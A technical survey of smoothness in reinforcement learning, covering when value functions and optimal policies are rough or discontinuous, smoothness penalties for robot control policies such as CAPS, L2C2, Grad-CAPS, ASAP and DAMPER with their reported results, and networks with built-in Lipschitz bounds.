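The exponent β comes from the time two trajectories take to separate. If they start a distance d apart in a state space of diameter D, they need at least ln(D/d)/ln L steps to reach opposite ends of it. Their rewards can then be completely different, but discounting multiplies those rewards by at most (d/D)ᵝ. For γ = 0.99 and L = 1.02, β is about 0.51. Two states a ten-thousandth of the diameter apart need at least 465 steps to reach opposite ends, and rewards after that count less than 1% as much as immediate ones. If γL = 1, V is Hölder continuous for every exponent below 1.

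With an exponent near 1/2, moving two states 100 times closer together reduces the possible difference in value only about tenfold. The system that multiplies its state by L is an example. For γ = 0.99 and L = 1.02, V is 0 at s = 0, about 1.87 at s = 0.0001 and about 18.5 at s = 0.01. The average slope from s = 0 is about 1,850 to s = 0.01 and about 18,700 to s = 0.0001.

In another example from Harder and Peitz, the state x lies between 0 and 1, the next state is x^1.5 and the reward is x. State 1 never changes and earns a reward of 1 at every step, so V(1) = 100 for γ = 0.99. Every other state converges to 0. The value at 0.999 is only about 15, so lowering the starting state from 1 by 0.001 removes 85% of the value. With γ = 0.5, γL is 0.75 and the Lipschitz constant of V is only 4.

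In both examples V is steep only near an unstable point, but it can also be rough everywhere. Harder and Peitz cite a 1983 result that for the logistic map, x′ = 4x(1 − x), with reward x, V has no derivative at any point when γ ≥ 1/2, although the dynamics and reward are simple polynomials. If x = sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so V is a constant minus half the sum of the waves γⁿcos(2ⁿ⁺¹θ). Each wave is γ times the height of the one before and oscillates twice as fast, so its steepest slope is 2γ times as large, and the slopes do not shrink as n grows when γ ≥ 1/2.

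Adding a little Gaussian noise at every step makes V differentiable, because V then averages over nearby trajectories, but V can still be steep. Harder and Peitz plot an example using the logistic map with γ = 0.8 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, for which their derivative formula allows slopes of up to about 160.

### Fractal landscapes in the policy's parameters

A policy's return can be an equally rough function of the policy's parameters. A tiny change in a parameter slightly changes the first action, and unstable dynamics amplify the difference. In the long run, a small difference grows as e^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves that if λ exceeds ln(1/γ), the return is Hölder continuous in the parameters with exponent ln(1/γ)/λ. This is the formula from the previous section with λ in place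 of ln L.

The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but does not prove that it is rough. If the reward is constant, for instance, the return is flat even when the dynamics are chaotic. The evidence for roughness comes from examples. In one, a = θs and the next state is (1 − s)a, which is a logistic map with θ as its parameter. Wang and colleagues plot the total cost for θ between 3.3 and 3.9, where the system becomes chaotic. The curve grows more jagged as γ increases, which leaves gradient-based methods without a reliable direction to follow.

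They also tested small neural-network policies with random weights on three simulated tasks. To estimate smoothness, they perturbed the weights with noise of standard deviation σ and measured how the variance of the return depended on σ. For a Lipschitz return, the variance falls at least as fast as σ² as σ shrinks, so a log-log plot of variance against σ has a slope of about 2 or more. On an inverted pendulum, the slope was 1.98. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion, the estimated Hölder exponent was about 0.43. On a one-legged hopping robot, the slope was far below 2, and the return curve looked almost straight at γ = 0.8 but extremely jagged at γ = 0.99.

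These measurements show roughness at the scales tested, but they cannot establish that a derivative does not exist. Wang and colleagues approximated the infinite sum by its first 1,000 terms, and a finite sum of differentiable terms is differentiable, however steep it is. They also studied untrained policies, and the hopper's weights had a standard deviation of 10, which makes its network unusually steep. The landscape around a trained policy that stabilises the robot could be much smoother.

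Randomness in the policy helps only if it doesn't vanish. Wang and colleagues construct a policy whose randomness shrinks to zero as one of its parameters does. Its action distribution is Lipschitz in that parameter under the Wasserstein distance, yet the return is only Hölder continuous at zero. Noise of a fixed size, as in the result of Harder and Peitz, avoids this problem.

### Smooth values without smooth dynamics

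The condition γL < 1 is sufficient for a Lipschitz value function but not necessary. One reason is that L measures the largest expansion in a single step, whereas V depends on the whole trajectory. For example, if a state (x, v) moves to (0.9x + v, 0.9v) at each step, one step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of 1.53, but over many steps the distance shrinks to zero. For γ = 0.99, adding up the actual growth over all steps shows that V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 93L_r.

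The optimal value function can also be Lipschitz when the dynamics are discontinuous, if good actions compensate for the discontinuity. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*. States and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1. The system jumps to state 1 if the action is larger than the state, jumps to state 0 if it is smaller, and stays put if they are equal, so the dynamics are discontinuous. The goal is to reach state 1 eventually, without discounting. Action 1 achieves this from every state, so the optimal value function is constant.

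A discounted version behaves similarly. If the reward equals the state, the policy that always chooses action 1 is optimal, and its value function is s + γ/(1 − γ), which has Lipschitz constant 1. The policy that always chooses 0.5 has a discontinuous value function. Under that policy, a state just below 0.5 leads to 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while a state just above it leads to 0, 1, 0, 1. The value therefore jumps by γ/(1 + γ) at 0.5, which is almost 0.5 for γ = 0.99. During actor-critic training, the critic usually estimates the value of the current policy, so it may have to represent jumps that the optimal value function does not have.

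### Optimal policies that jump

Even when the optimal value function is Lipschitz, the optimal policy may not be. Suppose Q(s, a) has two peaks, one at a = −1 and the other at a = 1. As the state changes, the first peak slowly sinks and the second rises. The maximum value changes gradually, but the best action jumps from −1 to 1 when the second peak becomes higher. Even with a single peak, the best action can change quickly with the state if Q is nearly flat in the action.

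The optimal policy can be discontinuous in bang-bang control, where the best action is always at one of its limits. Suppose a cart at position s on a line can move at any velocity a between −1 and 1, and the reward is minus its distance from 0. In continuous time, it should move towards 0 at full speed, so the optimal action jumps from 1 to −1 at s = 0. In discrete time with s′ = s + 0.1a, full speed would overshoot near 0, and the optimal policy is −10s, clipped to [−1, 1]. Its Lipschitz constant is 10. With steps a tenth as long, it would be 100, so a higher control frequency requires a steeper policy for the same task.

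A flatter policy can perform almost as well here. With γ = 0.99 and a start at s = 1, the optimal policy has a total discounted cost of 5.34. Halving the slope to 5 raises the cost to 5.43, because the cart slows down only when it is already close to 0. The policy a = −s, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, has a cost of 9.17.

Passing an obstacle is different, because a compromise between two good actions can hit the obstacle. Suppose a robot starts at a sideways position y between −1 and 1, and an obstacle ahead blocks every position strictly between −1 and 1. The robot makes one sideways move a and receives reward −|a|, so it should move to the nearer edge. Its optimal value is −(1 − |y|), which has Lipschitz constant 1, but its optimal action jumps from −1 to 1 at y = 0.

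Suppose a continuous policy passes the obstacle on the left when the robot starts at one end and on the right when it starts at the other. The robot must then hit the obstacle from some starting positions in between, because its final position y + a changes continuously with y. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, the final position changes by at most 1 + L_π per unit of y, so the starting positions that cause a collision have a total width of at least 2/(1 + L_π). With L_π = 9, this minimum is 10% of all starting positions. A continuous policy can avoid collisions by always passing on the same side. For example, a = 1 − y always goes to the right edge and has Lipschitz constant 1, but the robot travels an average distance of 1 instead of 0.5.

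A stochastic policy can instead choose randomly between the two edges near y = 0, with probabilities that change gradually with y. Its action distribution is then Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance even though no sampled action leads to a collision. A Gaussian policy can't do this because it has only one peak. If its mean moves continuously from one side to the other, its most likely action leads to a collision for some starting positions.

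Contact with the ground can cause jumps in the policy, the dynamics and the value function. Pushing with a leg achieves nothing while the foot is in the air, so if pushing uses energy, the best action changes abruptly when the foot lands. Impacts also change velocities abruptly. Suppose two balls fall at 3 metres per second, one a millimetre above the other, and bounce without losing speed. For a third of a millisecond, one moves up while the other moves down, and their velocities differ by 6 metres per second. This difference is the same however small the gap is, so the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant at the bounce. The value function can still be Lipschitz, because the difference lasts for less time when the gap is smaller. If the reward is the velocity, the bounce makes the balls' total rewards differ by only about twice the gap.

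Some impacts do make V discontinuous. If a robot's foot lands just short of a stair, the robot falls, but if the foot lands a millimetre further, it supports the robot. V therefore has a jump just before landing. A few steps earlier, the robot could still stretch its leg slightly further with little loss of reward, so the optimal value changes gradually there.

### What a smoothness constraint assumes

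Limiting a critic's Lipschitz constant to K assumes that the true value function changes by little more than K per unit of distance. If two states are d apart and their true values differ by Δ, the critic can assign them values that differ by at most Kd, so it must be wrong by at least (Δ − Kd)/2 in one of them. In the system that multiplies its state by L, with γ = 0.99 and L = 1.005, V rises by about 18.9 between s = 0 and s = 0.1. A critic with constant 50 can rise by only 5, so it is wrong by at least 6.9 in one of these states, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network.

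A limit K that suits one reward scale and discount factor may be far too tight for another. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes V ten times steeper. With L = 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 also raises the bound on V's Lipschitz constant tenfold, from 10L_r to 100L_r.

By the same calculation, if the optimal action jumps by J, a continuous policy must be wrong by at least J/2 arbitrarily close to the jump, whatever its Lipschitz constant. A larger constant only narrows the region where the error is large. For example, a ramp from −1 to 1 with slope K has width 2/K. The lost return depends on Q for actions between the two optimal ones. In the cart example, actions between full speed left and full speed right lose almost no return close to 0, but in the obstacle example, intermediate actions cause collisions.

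A finite set of samples isn't enough to establish an upper bound on a value function's Lipschitz constant. Grover and colleagues construct Lipschitz value functions that equal 1 at every sampled state but come close to 0 in between, and these functions can have arbitrarily large constants. Their algorithm for computing guaranteed bounds on the value therefore requires the user to supply the constant. They also describe a variant that allows jumps at known boundaries and uses a separate constant in each region. This could suit a robot that can sense when its foot touches the ground, but a designer would have to know where the boundaries are before training.

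## Penalties that smooth the policy during training

The simplest way to flatten a policy is to add a smoothness penalty to the actor's loss. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_actor(θ) + λP(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_actor is the loss that the learning method already uses, often the negative of the critic's estimate. P grows when two related states receive different actions, and λ sets its strength. At each update, the program draws a batch of states, computes both terms and moves θ a small step against the gradient of their sum. The trained network runs as fast as an unpenalised one, whereas LipsNet, a network with a built-in limit, needs extra computation for every action. A penalty proves no Lipschitz bound, however, because it compares only the states in the batches.

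A penalty trades return against smoothness without setting a fixed limit on the policy's slope. Suppose the policy is a = θs and the actor's loss is c(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best slope. With the penalty λθ², training ends at θ = cθ*/(c + λ). If θ* = 10 and λ = 1, the final slope is 9 for c = 9 and 5 for c = 1. Kobayashi (2022) uses this effect in *L2C2* to justify a single λ for the whole state space. The policy can stay steep where flattening it would greatly increase the actor's loss, and it becomes flatter elsewhere.

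### The worst nearby state

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, compare each visited state with the nearby state whose action differs most. For a deterministic policy, the penalty in their method, SR²L, is

P(θ) = average over visited states s of max ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖², where s̃ is at most ε away from s.

For a linear policy with Lipschitz constant L, this is L²ε², so it measures the local Lipschitz constant directly.

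The program searches for the worst s̃ by starting from a small random displacement δ, because the gradient of the squared difference between the actions at s and s + δ is zero at δ = 0. It then moves δ in the direction that increases the difference, and if δ leaves the allowed ball, projects it back to the nearest point inside. After ten steps, it holds s + δ fixed and updates the weights to bring the two actions closer. The search can stop at a local maximum and therefore underestimate the worst case. It also needs ten extra gradient calculations for every state in the batch.

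Shen and colleagues added the penalty to two learning methods. One was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which trains a stochastic policy and limits how far each update can change its action distributions. For TRPO, they replaced the squared distance with the average of the KL divergences in both directions. For their Gaussian policies, this amounts to the squared distance between the mean actions, divided by σ². Since σ is also learned, training can lower the penalty by making the policy more random without making its mean action smoother.

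Shen and colleagues tried the penalty in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that learns from stored experience. They applied it to the actor and, separately, to the critic. The critic's version adds λ · max (Q(s̃, a) − Q(s, a))² to the critic's loss, with the action held fixed. This doesn't necessarily flatten the policy. For example, if Q(s, a) = −k(a − 10s)², lowering k makes Q flatter in the state, but the best action is still 10s.

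Shen and colleagues trained ten policies from different initial weights for each method and task, with 500,000 environment steps per policy. The tasks involved controlling simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including a swimmer, a two-legged cheetah and a four-legged ant. With the penalty, TRPO reached a higher average return on all four tasks and varied less between initial weights. On the swimmer and the cheetah, the gain came mostly from improvement in the worst runs. Both DDPG variants also outperformed plain DDPG. However, they chose ε and λ by grid search and left the unpenalised agents at the software's default settings, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

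They also disturbed the observations of trained policies, either at random or with the same ten-step search that the penalty uses. Return fell more slowly for the penalised policies under both disturbances. The search favours these policies because it maximises the change in action, which training had already reduced, and the largest change in action does not always lose the most return.

### Successive states and random neighbours

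Mysore and colleagues wanted to stop the jitter of learned controllers, and they doubted that comparing nearby states would be enough. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), has two penalties:

λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ + λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

The temporal term compares the policy's actions in successive states. The spatial term compares its actions in s_t and in a random neighbour s̄_t, drawn from a Gaussian distribution around s_t whose spread matches the expected sensor noise. Each transition already contains s_t and s_{t+1}, so CAPS needs only two more evaluations of the policy and no search.

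Sampling a random neighbouring state tests a policy's smoothness less strictly than finding the worst one. If a policy has 48 inputs and reacts to only one direction, a displacement of length ε along that direction changes the action by Lε, but a random displacement of the same length produces a squared change that is on average 48 times smaller. The temporal term's weakness is that it does not divide by the distance the state has moved, so it penalises a quick response to a stumble as heavily as equally large jitter in a robot that is standing still.

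Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four learning methods on four simulated tasks, training 11 agents for each combination. The average oscillation score fell in all 16 combinations, but the effect on return varied. On the four-legged robot, CAPS lowered the score of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO, from 0.0061 to 0.0016 and raised its return from 3,735 to 4,257. On the pendulum, CAPS lowered DDPG's score from 0.048 to 0.007, but the return also fell, from −146 to −188, because the smoother agents took longer to reach the goal.

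They then trained a quadrotor controller in simulation to follow a pilot's commands for the rate of rotation about three axes, and flew it on a real drone. They compared it with a conventional, tuned PID controller and with the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to achieve smooth control with an elaborate reward.

| Controller in real flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Oscillation score × 1000 |
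|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| PPO with temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| PPO with spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO with both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, the basis for the paper's claim of an almost 80% cut in power use. CAPS's tracking error was 79% larger, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS agents could fly, and each needed a tenth of Neuroflight's training data.

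The CAPS agents also had a simpler reward than Neuroflight, based on tracking error and a minimum thrust, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The two agents trained with only one term are a better test. From simulation to real flight, the oscillation score rose about twentyfold with the temporal term alone and about eightfold with both terms. Mysore and colleagues had expected this, because the temporal term smooths the policy only along simulated trajectories, and a real drone deviates from them.

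### Over-smoothing

The temporal term of CAPS is zero only if the action never changes along a trajectory. This requires the same action in all states connected by transitions, so a large λ_T pushes the policy towards a single action regardless of state. A constant policy also minimizes the spatial term. Researchers call this loss of necessary reactions over-smoothing.

Kobayashi observed it on four simulated tasks with noisy observations. He trained with 18 random seeds and measured the return and the average change in action per step.

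| Return / change in action | Pendulum swing-up | Reaching arm | One-legged hopper | Four-legged ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 650 / 0.084 | 14.7 / 0.132 | 1,562 / 0.157 | 2,724 / 0.635 |
| CAPS | 240 / 0.026 | −1.6 / 0.003 | 762 / 0.004 | 911 / 0.002 |
| L2C2 | 694 / 0.075 | 15.4 / 0.096 | 2,092 / 0.174 | 2,763 / 0.531 |

On the ant, the CAPS policy hardly varied its actions. On the swing-up task, it could not switch from swinging the pendulum to balancing it. Kobayashi took the weights from the official CAPS code and did not tune them for his tasks or his learning method, so these results show the effect of an unsuitable weight but do not show that CAPS fails on such tasks in general. Mysore and colleagues did tune the weights, and in their tests CAPS raised the average return of all four learning methods on their ant task by 12% to 25%.

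No value of λ suits every task, because its effect depends on the size of the actor's loss. If that loss is the negative of Q, multiplying all rewards by ten makes its gradient ten times larger but leaves the penalty's gradient unchanged, so λ must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Shen and colleagues ran a grid search over values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Some of the methods below try to make the results less sensitive to λ.

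### Neighbourhoods scaled by the actual transition

L2C2, short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, uses the robot's movement to decide which states should have similar actions. If the state moves from s to s′ in one step, L2C2 draws a neighbour s̃ from a box centred on s, with s′ at one corner. For example, if one joint angle changes by 0.1 and another by 0.001, the box extends 0.1 either way in the first angle and 0.001 in the second. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the scale of each sensor. However, the box has no width along a variable that stays constant, such as a fixed speed command, so the penalty doesn't smooth the policy's response to errors in that variable.

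The penalty divides the difference between the policies at s and s̃ by the distance between these states, relative to the size of the box. In Kobayashi's experiments, the penalty's weight fell from 1 near s to 0.01 at the edge of the box. Since s′ lies at a corner, the penalty hardly restricts the difference between the actions in s and s′, which prevents the drift towards a constant action. In the table above, L2C2 matched or exceeded the average return of the unpenalised agent on all four tasks. It reduced the change in action on three of them, but by at most 27%. Kobayashi also penalised the value function in the same way, which made little difference to the results.

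Four years later, Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the original L2C2 barely smooths policies, and traced this to three faults. One is the saturating Hellinger distance, which they replaced with a form of KL divergence. Another is the way neighbours are weighted. A neighbour counts as close to s only if it is close in every variable, and with 48 variables the largest relative displacement averages 48/49, or 0.98. Nearly every neighbour is therefore near the edge of the box and gets close to the minimum weight. Raising the distance to a high power corrects this. If the weight limits differ by a factor of 100, the average weight becomes about ten times the minimum.

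The remaining fault was averaging over the batch, which gives a state that is already smooth as much weight as a very steep one. The redesigned method combines the penalties p₁, …, p_N as

T · ln(exp(p₁/T) + … + exp(p_N/T)),

where T is their current average. With two penalties of 0.1 and 1.9, T is 1, and the larger penalty receives 86% of the total weight in the gradient instead of half. This brings the penalty closer to the definition of the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the worst case.

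In tests on three simulated tasks with two learning methods, 20 random seeds and noisy observations, the redesigned L2C2 gave smoother actions than the original in all six combinations of task and method, and a higher return than no penalty in five. Removing any one of the changes made the results clearly worse, although the new weights mattered least. On a separate ant task, where the aim was to run as fast as possible, stronger penalties made the motion smoother but lowered the return.

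The redesigned method also worked on a real quadruped, the Unitree Go2. In ten trials with a fixed series of velocity commands, the robot moved its joints more smoothly and did less mechanical work with the penalty than without it. Its tracking error was about the same at the end of training but higher after 8,000 of the 20,000 iterations, so the penalty may have slowed learning. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, only the unpenalised robot fell. The trials appear to repeat one trained policy per method, so they give little evidence of how much the outcome varies between training runs.

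### Changes of action changes

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem with jitter is the reversals, and that a steady change is harmless. Their method, Grad-CAPS, keeps only a temporal term and compares each change of action with the next one:

‖(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})‖ = ‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖

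The temporal term of CAPS adds up to 0.4 for both a steady ramp of actions (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and a zigzag (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), because each has four changes of size 0.1. The Grad-CAPS term is 0 for the ramp, because all its changes are equal. For the zigzag it is 0.6, because the changes alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, and each of the three pairs of consecutive changes contributes 0.2.

The Grad-CAPS penalty also preserves more of a slow, useful motion while suppressing a zigzag more strongly. Suppose we could choose every action freely, and minimised the squared distance to an ideal sequence plus λ times a squared penalty. With λ = 10, penalising the change between successive actions shrinks an ideal wave with a period of 20 steps to 51% of its amplitude, while penalising the change in those changes, as Grad-CAPS does, leaves 91%. For a wave that reverses at every step, the remaining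 amplitudes are 2.4% and 0.6% respectively.

This penalty can still over-smooth the policy, because making all changes smaller also lowers it. Lee and colleagues therefore wanted to divide it by the net displacement over two steps, a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}. A zigzag would then have the same penalty at any scale, and a steady change would have almost none. To avoid dividing by very small numbers, they instead multiply the penalty by tanh(1/displacement). For a single action between −1 and 1, the displacement is at most 2, so this factor lies between 0.46 and 1 and reduces the penalty by slightly more than half at most. A later version by Kwak and Hwang divides by the tanh of the displacement, which for small actions is much closer to dividing by the displacement itself.

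In a toy task, agents had to follow a cosine wave. The average return was −16.6 without a penalty, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with Grad-CAPS. Varying the penalty weight from 0.05 to 3 hardly affected agents trained with Grad-CAPS, but those trained with CAPS zigzagged at low weights and flattened the wave at high ones.

Lee and colleagues also trained larger simulated robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards randomness to encourage exploration. On the humanoid, Grad-CAPS raised the return from 7,530 to 8,014 and cut the average change in action by a third. On the cheetah, CAPS cut the change in action by 39% but lowered the return from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS left the return nearly unchanged at 13,092 but cut the change in action by only 10%. Lee and colleagues evaluated the best policy of each kind over ten episodes, so these results do not show how reliably training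 produces such a policy.

A penalty on changes in the action's rate of change does not limit a policy's Lipschitz constant. For example, the policy a = 100s has zero penalty while the state moves at a constant velocity. The penalty responds to its steep slope only when noise or other irregular movement occurs during training.

### The gradient of the log-probability

Chen and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-constrained policies in 2024 for humanoid walking. The method penalises the average of ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖², the squared norm of the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the state. It evaluates this gradient at each visited state, so it doesn't need a second state for comparison. The program computes the gradient by automatic differentiation, then differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. The method works with any policy that has a differentiable probability,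 but the second derivative takes extra computation.

This gradient grows as the policy becomes less random. If a Gaussian policy's σ falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, the penalty on the same Jacobian becomes 100 times larger, so a penalty weight that is mild at the start can be severe near the end.

The penalty also misses changes in the action a short distance from a visited state. If the action is constant around that state and jumps just beyond it, the gradient at the state is zero. Kobayashi and Yamanaka compared the penalty with other methods and found that, under one of the two learning methods, the policy jittered on a double pendulum with noisy observations. The penalty did not smooth consistently in the other cases either. They had chosen its weight so that training worked on the double pendulum, and their tasks did not include a humanoid, so the comparison doesn't contradict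 the use Chen and colleagues designed it for.

### The action predicted from the preceding state

Kwak and Hwang object that CAPS and L2C2 compare real states with artificial ones that the robot may never encounter. In their method, ASAP, two states are similar if both can follow the same preceding state. The program can't return to that state and try again, so it trains a second output of the policy network, π_P(s_{t−1}), to predict the next action. The alignment penalty is

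‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_{t−1})‖².

Each update first moves the policy's action towards the prediction while holding the prediction fixed. It then trains the predictor by moving the prediction towards the action while holding the action fixed. The two steps have separate weights. Grad-CAPS uses another penalty.

The best prediction is the average next action, so the alignment penalty measures how much the action varies among the possible next states. If the next state is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the policy a = 10s has an average penalty of 1, and a = s has one of 0.01. If the next state is always the same, a perfect predictor makes the penalty zero for any policy. In a deterministic simulator, the alignment penalty therefore works only because the exploring policy chooses random actions or because the predictor is inaccurate. Kwak and Hwang acknowledge that a lot of noise may make the neighbourhood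 too large for a useful local constraint, and they suggest adjusting the penalty's weight.

Their comparison reports both return and oscillation. The scores below are for PPO and SAC on a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

| Return / oscillation score | Hopper, PPO | Walker, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 / 1.71 | 2,654 / 1.76 | 3,349 / 0.86 | 4,476 / 0.82 |
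| CAPS | 2,362 / 0.28 | 2,179 / 0.57 | 3,413 / 0.79 | 4,320 / 0.82 |
| Original L2C2 | 2,345 / 1.34 | 2,014 / 1.69 | 3,455 / 0.89 | 4,472 / 0.86 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 / 0.19 | 1,967 / 0.34 | 3,190 / 0.59 | 4,339 / 0.61 |
| ASAP | 2,691 / 0.18 | 3,128 / 0.35 | 3,448 / 0.50 | 4,665 / 0.58 |

ASAP cut oscillation by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC over six tasks. The differences in return are much less certain, since the standard deviations with PPO were between about 900 and 1,200 on these two robots. Most of the smoothing with PPO came from the Grad-CAPS term. On the hopper, that term alone lowered the score from 1.71 to 0.24, and adding alignment lowered it to 0.18. On the walker, the term lowered the score from 1.76 to 0.54, and adding alignment lowered it to 0.35.

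ASAP also reduced oscillation on tasks closer to real robotics. When a simulated arm had to reach a target, oscillation fell by 31%, and the average distance between the hand and the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, oscillation fell by 60% and the average return hardly changed, but its standard deviation doubled. Kwak and Hwang think that the penalty suppressed exploration and that some training runs therefore failed to learn the task properly. Kobayashi suspected the same cause when some of his L2C2 agents learned slowly or failed on the ant task.

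### Controlling the gradient instead of the weight

*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) returns to a single penalty on the squared difference between successive actions, but replaces the fixed weight with a rule for combining gradients. Let g_R be the gradient of the actor's loss and g_T the gradient of the penalty. If the two conflict, *DAMPER* removes the part of g_T that directly opposes g_R. It then rescales g_T relative to the length of g_R.

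For example, let g_R = (1, 0) and g_T = (−0.03, 0.04). The first component of g_T opposes g_R, so it is removed, leaving (0, 0.04). The original g_T has length 0.05, a twentieth of the length of g_R, so the strongest setting multiplies the remainder by 20, giving a combined gradient of (1, 0.8). The weakest setting leaves the remainder unchanged, giving (1, 0.04). A parameter between 0 and 1 selects a point between these settings. Since rescaling puts both gradients in the same units, multiplying all rewards by ten changes the balance much less than it would with a fixed λ.

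Ko and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step along the combined gradient always reduces the actor's loss. The proof assumes a fixed critic and batch, so it does not guarantee a higher return when the critic is wrong or when the new actions lead to new states. At the strongest setting, smoothing also has no natural stopping point, because the program enlarges g_T to the length of g_R before removing any conflict between the two, even if the policy is already smooth and g_T is tiny.

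The method reduced oscillation in all 12 combinations of six tasks with two algorithms, SAC and TD3 (an improved version of DDPG), and had the lowest oscillation score of all the methods tested in eight of them. On a simulated lunar lander with TD3, the score fell from 1.82 to 0.31 and the return rose from 206 to 266. On the hopper, also with TD3, the score fell from 3.06 to 0.24, but the return was lower than without a penalty. Ko and colleagues report similar trade-offs in several walking tasks. They trained only five agents per combination, so small differences in return are weak evidence.

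The older methods also rank differently in their results. With TD3 on the hopper, ASAP had an oscillation score of 1.87, worse than CAPS at 1.73 and Grad-CAPS at 1.29, and its return was 2,581, against 3,604 without a penalty. In Kwak and Hwang's tests on the same robot with PPO and SAC, ASAP was the smoothest. No single penalty therefore has the best balance of return and smoothness across learning methods. The original L2C2, however, smooths very little in all of the papers.

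### A cost in the reward instead

A simpler approach, common in robot control, subtracts a penalty such as c‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² from the reward at every step. The penalty depends on the previous action, so the state must include that action. Otherwise the same state and action can lead to different rewards, and the critic cannot predict the return correctly.

With a reward term that discourages abrupt action changes, the critic's estimate includes future changes, so the agent can learn to choose an action now that avoids abrupt changes later. A penalty on the policy lacks this advantage because it compares actions in recorded states and ignores how a different action would have changed the states that followed. However, the penalty's gradient can be computed exactly, while the reward term influences the policy only through an estimated value. Mysore and colleagues give this as their main reason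 for preferring penalties.

A penalty on action changes in the reward usually also penalizes the agent's exploration noise. If a policy for 12 motors adds independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to each motor's action at each time step, the expected value of ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² is 0.96 even when the policy's average action is constant. The agent can reduce this penalty by exploring less. A penalty computed from the average actions, as in CAPS, excludes the noise.

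Another option is to filter the actions after training. Mysore and colleagues tried this on a toy task, and the controller overshot or oscillated with two of the filters and lost control completely with another. The network had learned to control a system that responded immediately, and the filter delayed the response.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, argue that smoothness penalties in the reward can stop a humanoid from learning fast movements. They trained an 80-kilogram robot to imitate recorded human motions. Even when they trained only on the motions it had failed to imitate, it still failed on some, particularly those with rapid changes of direction or difficult balance. For the fast motions, they trained a specialist policy without reward penalties for effort and abrupt actions. They kept the reward penalties for exceeding joint or torque limits and used a separate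 penalty on the policy to keep its actions smooth. The policy penalty allows large changes of action when tracking requires them, as long as the changes are orderly.

Jiang and colleagues' ablation compares specialists trained with no smoothness penalty, with CAPS and with Grad-CAPS. None of them has a smoothness term in the reward, so the ablation tests the choice of penalty separately from the removal of that term. The complete system learned more of the difficult motions than a strong baseline and tracked new motions better. However, it also included a second specialist, trained at first with reduced gravity, and they combined the specialists into one policy and trained it further. We therefore can't tell from the overall improvement how much they gained by moving smoothness from the reward to the policy's loss.

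## Networks with a Lipschitz bound built in

A penalty compares actions only in the states of a training batch, so the policy may still be steep elsewhere. An architecture can prevent this by using a fixed formula to compute the network's weights from freely trained parameters. Whatever values the parameters take, the formula keeps the network's Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen number K. The bound therefore holds from the first update, even in states that the robot never visits. However, it applies only to the part of the controller that the formula covers. *APECS* (2025) transforms the output of such a network nonlinearly, so it derives a separate bound for the complete controller.

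### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation stores an ordinary matrix W for each layer but runs the network with W/‖W‖. Each layer then has spectral norm 1, so by the layer-product bound, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Multiplying the output by K raises the bound to K. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) multiplies both the input and the output by √K, which gives the same bound. It also clips the output at the motor's limits, which doesn't raise the bound because clipping has Lipschitz constant 1.

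Programs usually estimate ‖W‖ with one step of power iteration per update, starting from the previous update's result. The weights change little between updates, so the estimate stays accurate, though usually slightly low. If it is 5% too low in each of three layers, the product of the three norms is 1.17 instead of 1. Running more iterations after training and dividing each matrix by the new estimate removes the excess. The program can then store the normalised matrices, so the policy runs as fast as an ordinary network.

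The drawback is that the network may be unable to represent some functions whose Lipschitz constant is within the bound K. Take a network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of rectifiers, each contributing vᵢ relu(wᵢx + bᵢ). Each rectifier adds a kink where the slope changes by |vᵢwᵢ|. If the vectors v and w have length 1, these changes total at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, so this network can't represent it. With K = 1, the steepest multiple of |x| the network can represent is |x|/2, no matter how many units it has. To represent |x| itself, the designer has to set K = 2, which makes the guaranteed bound twice the function's actual Lipschitz constant.

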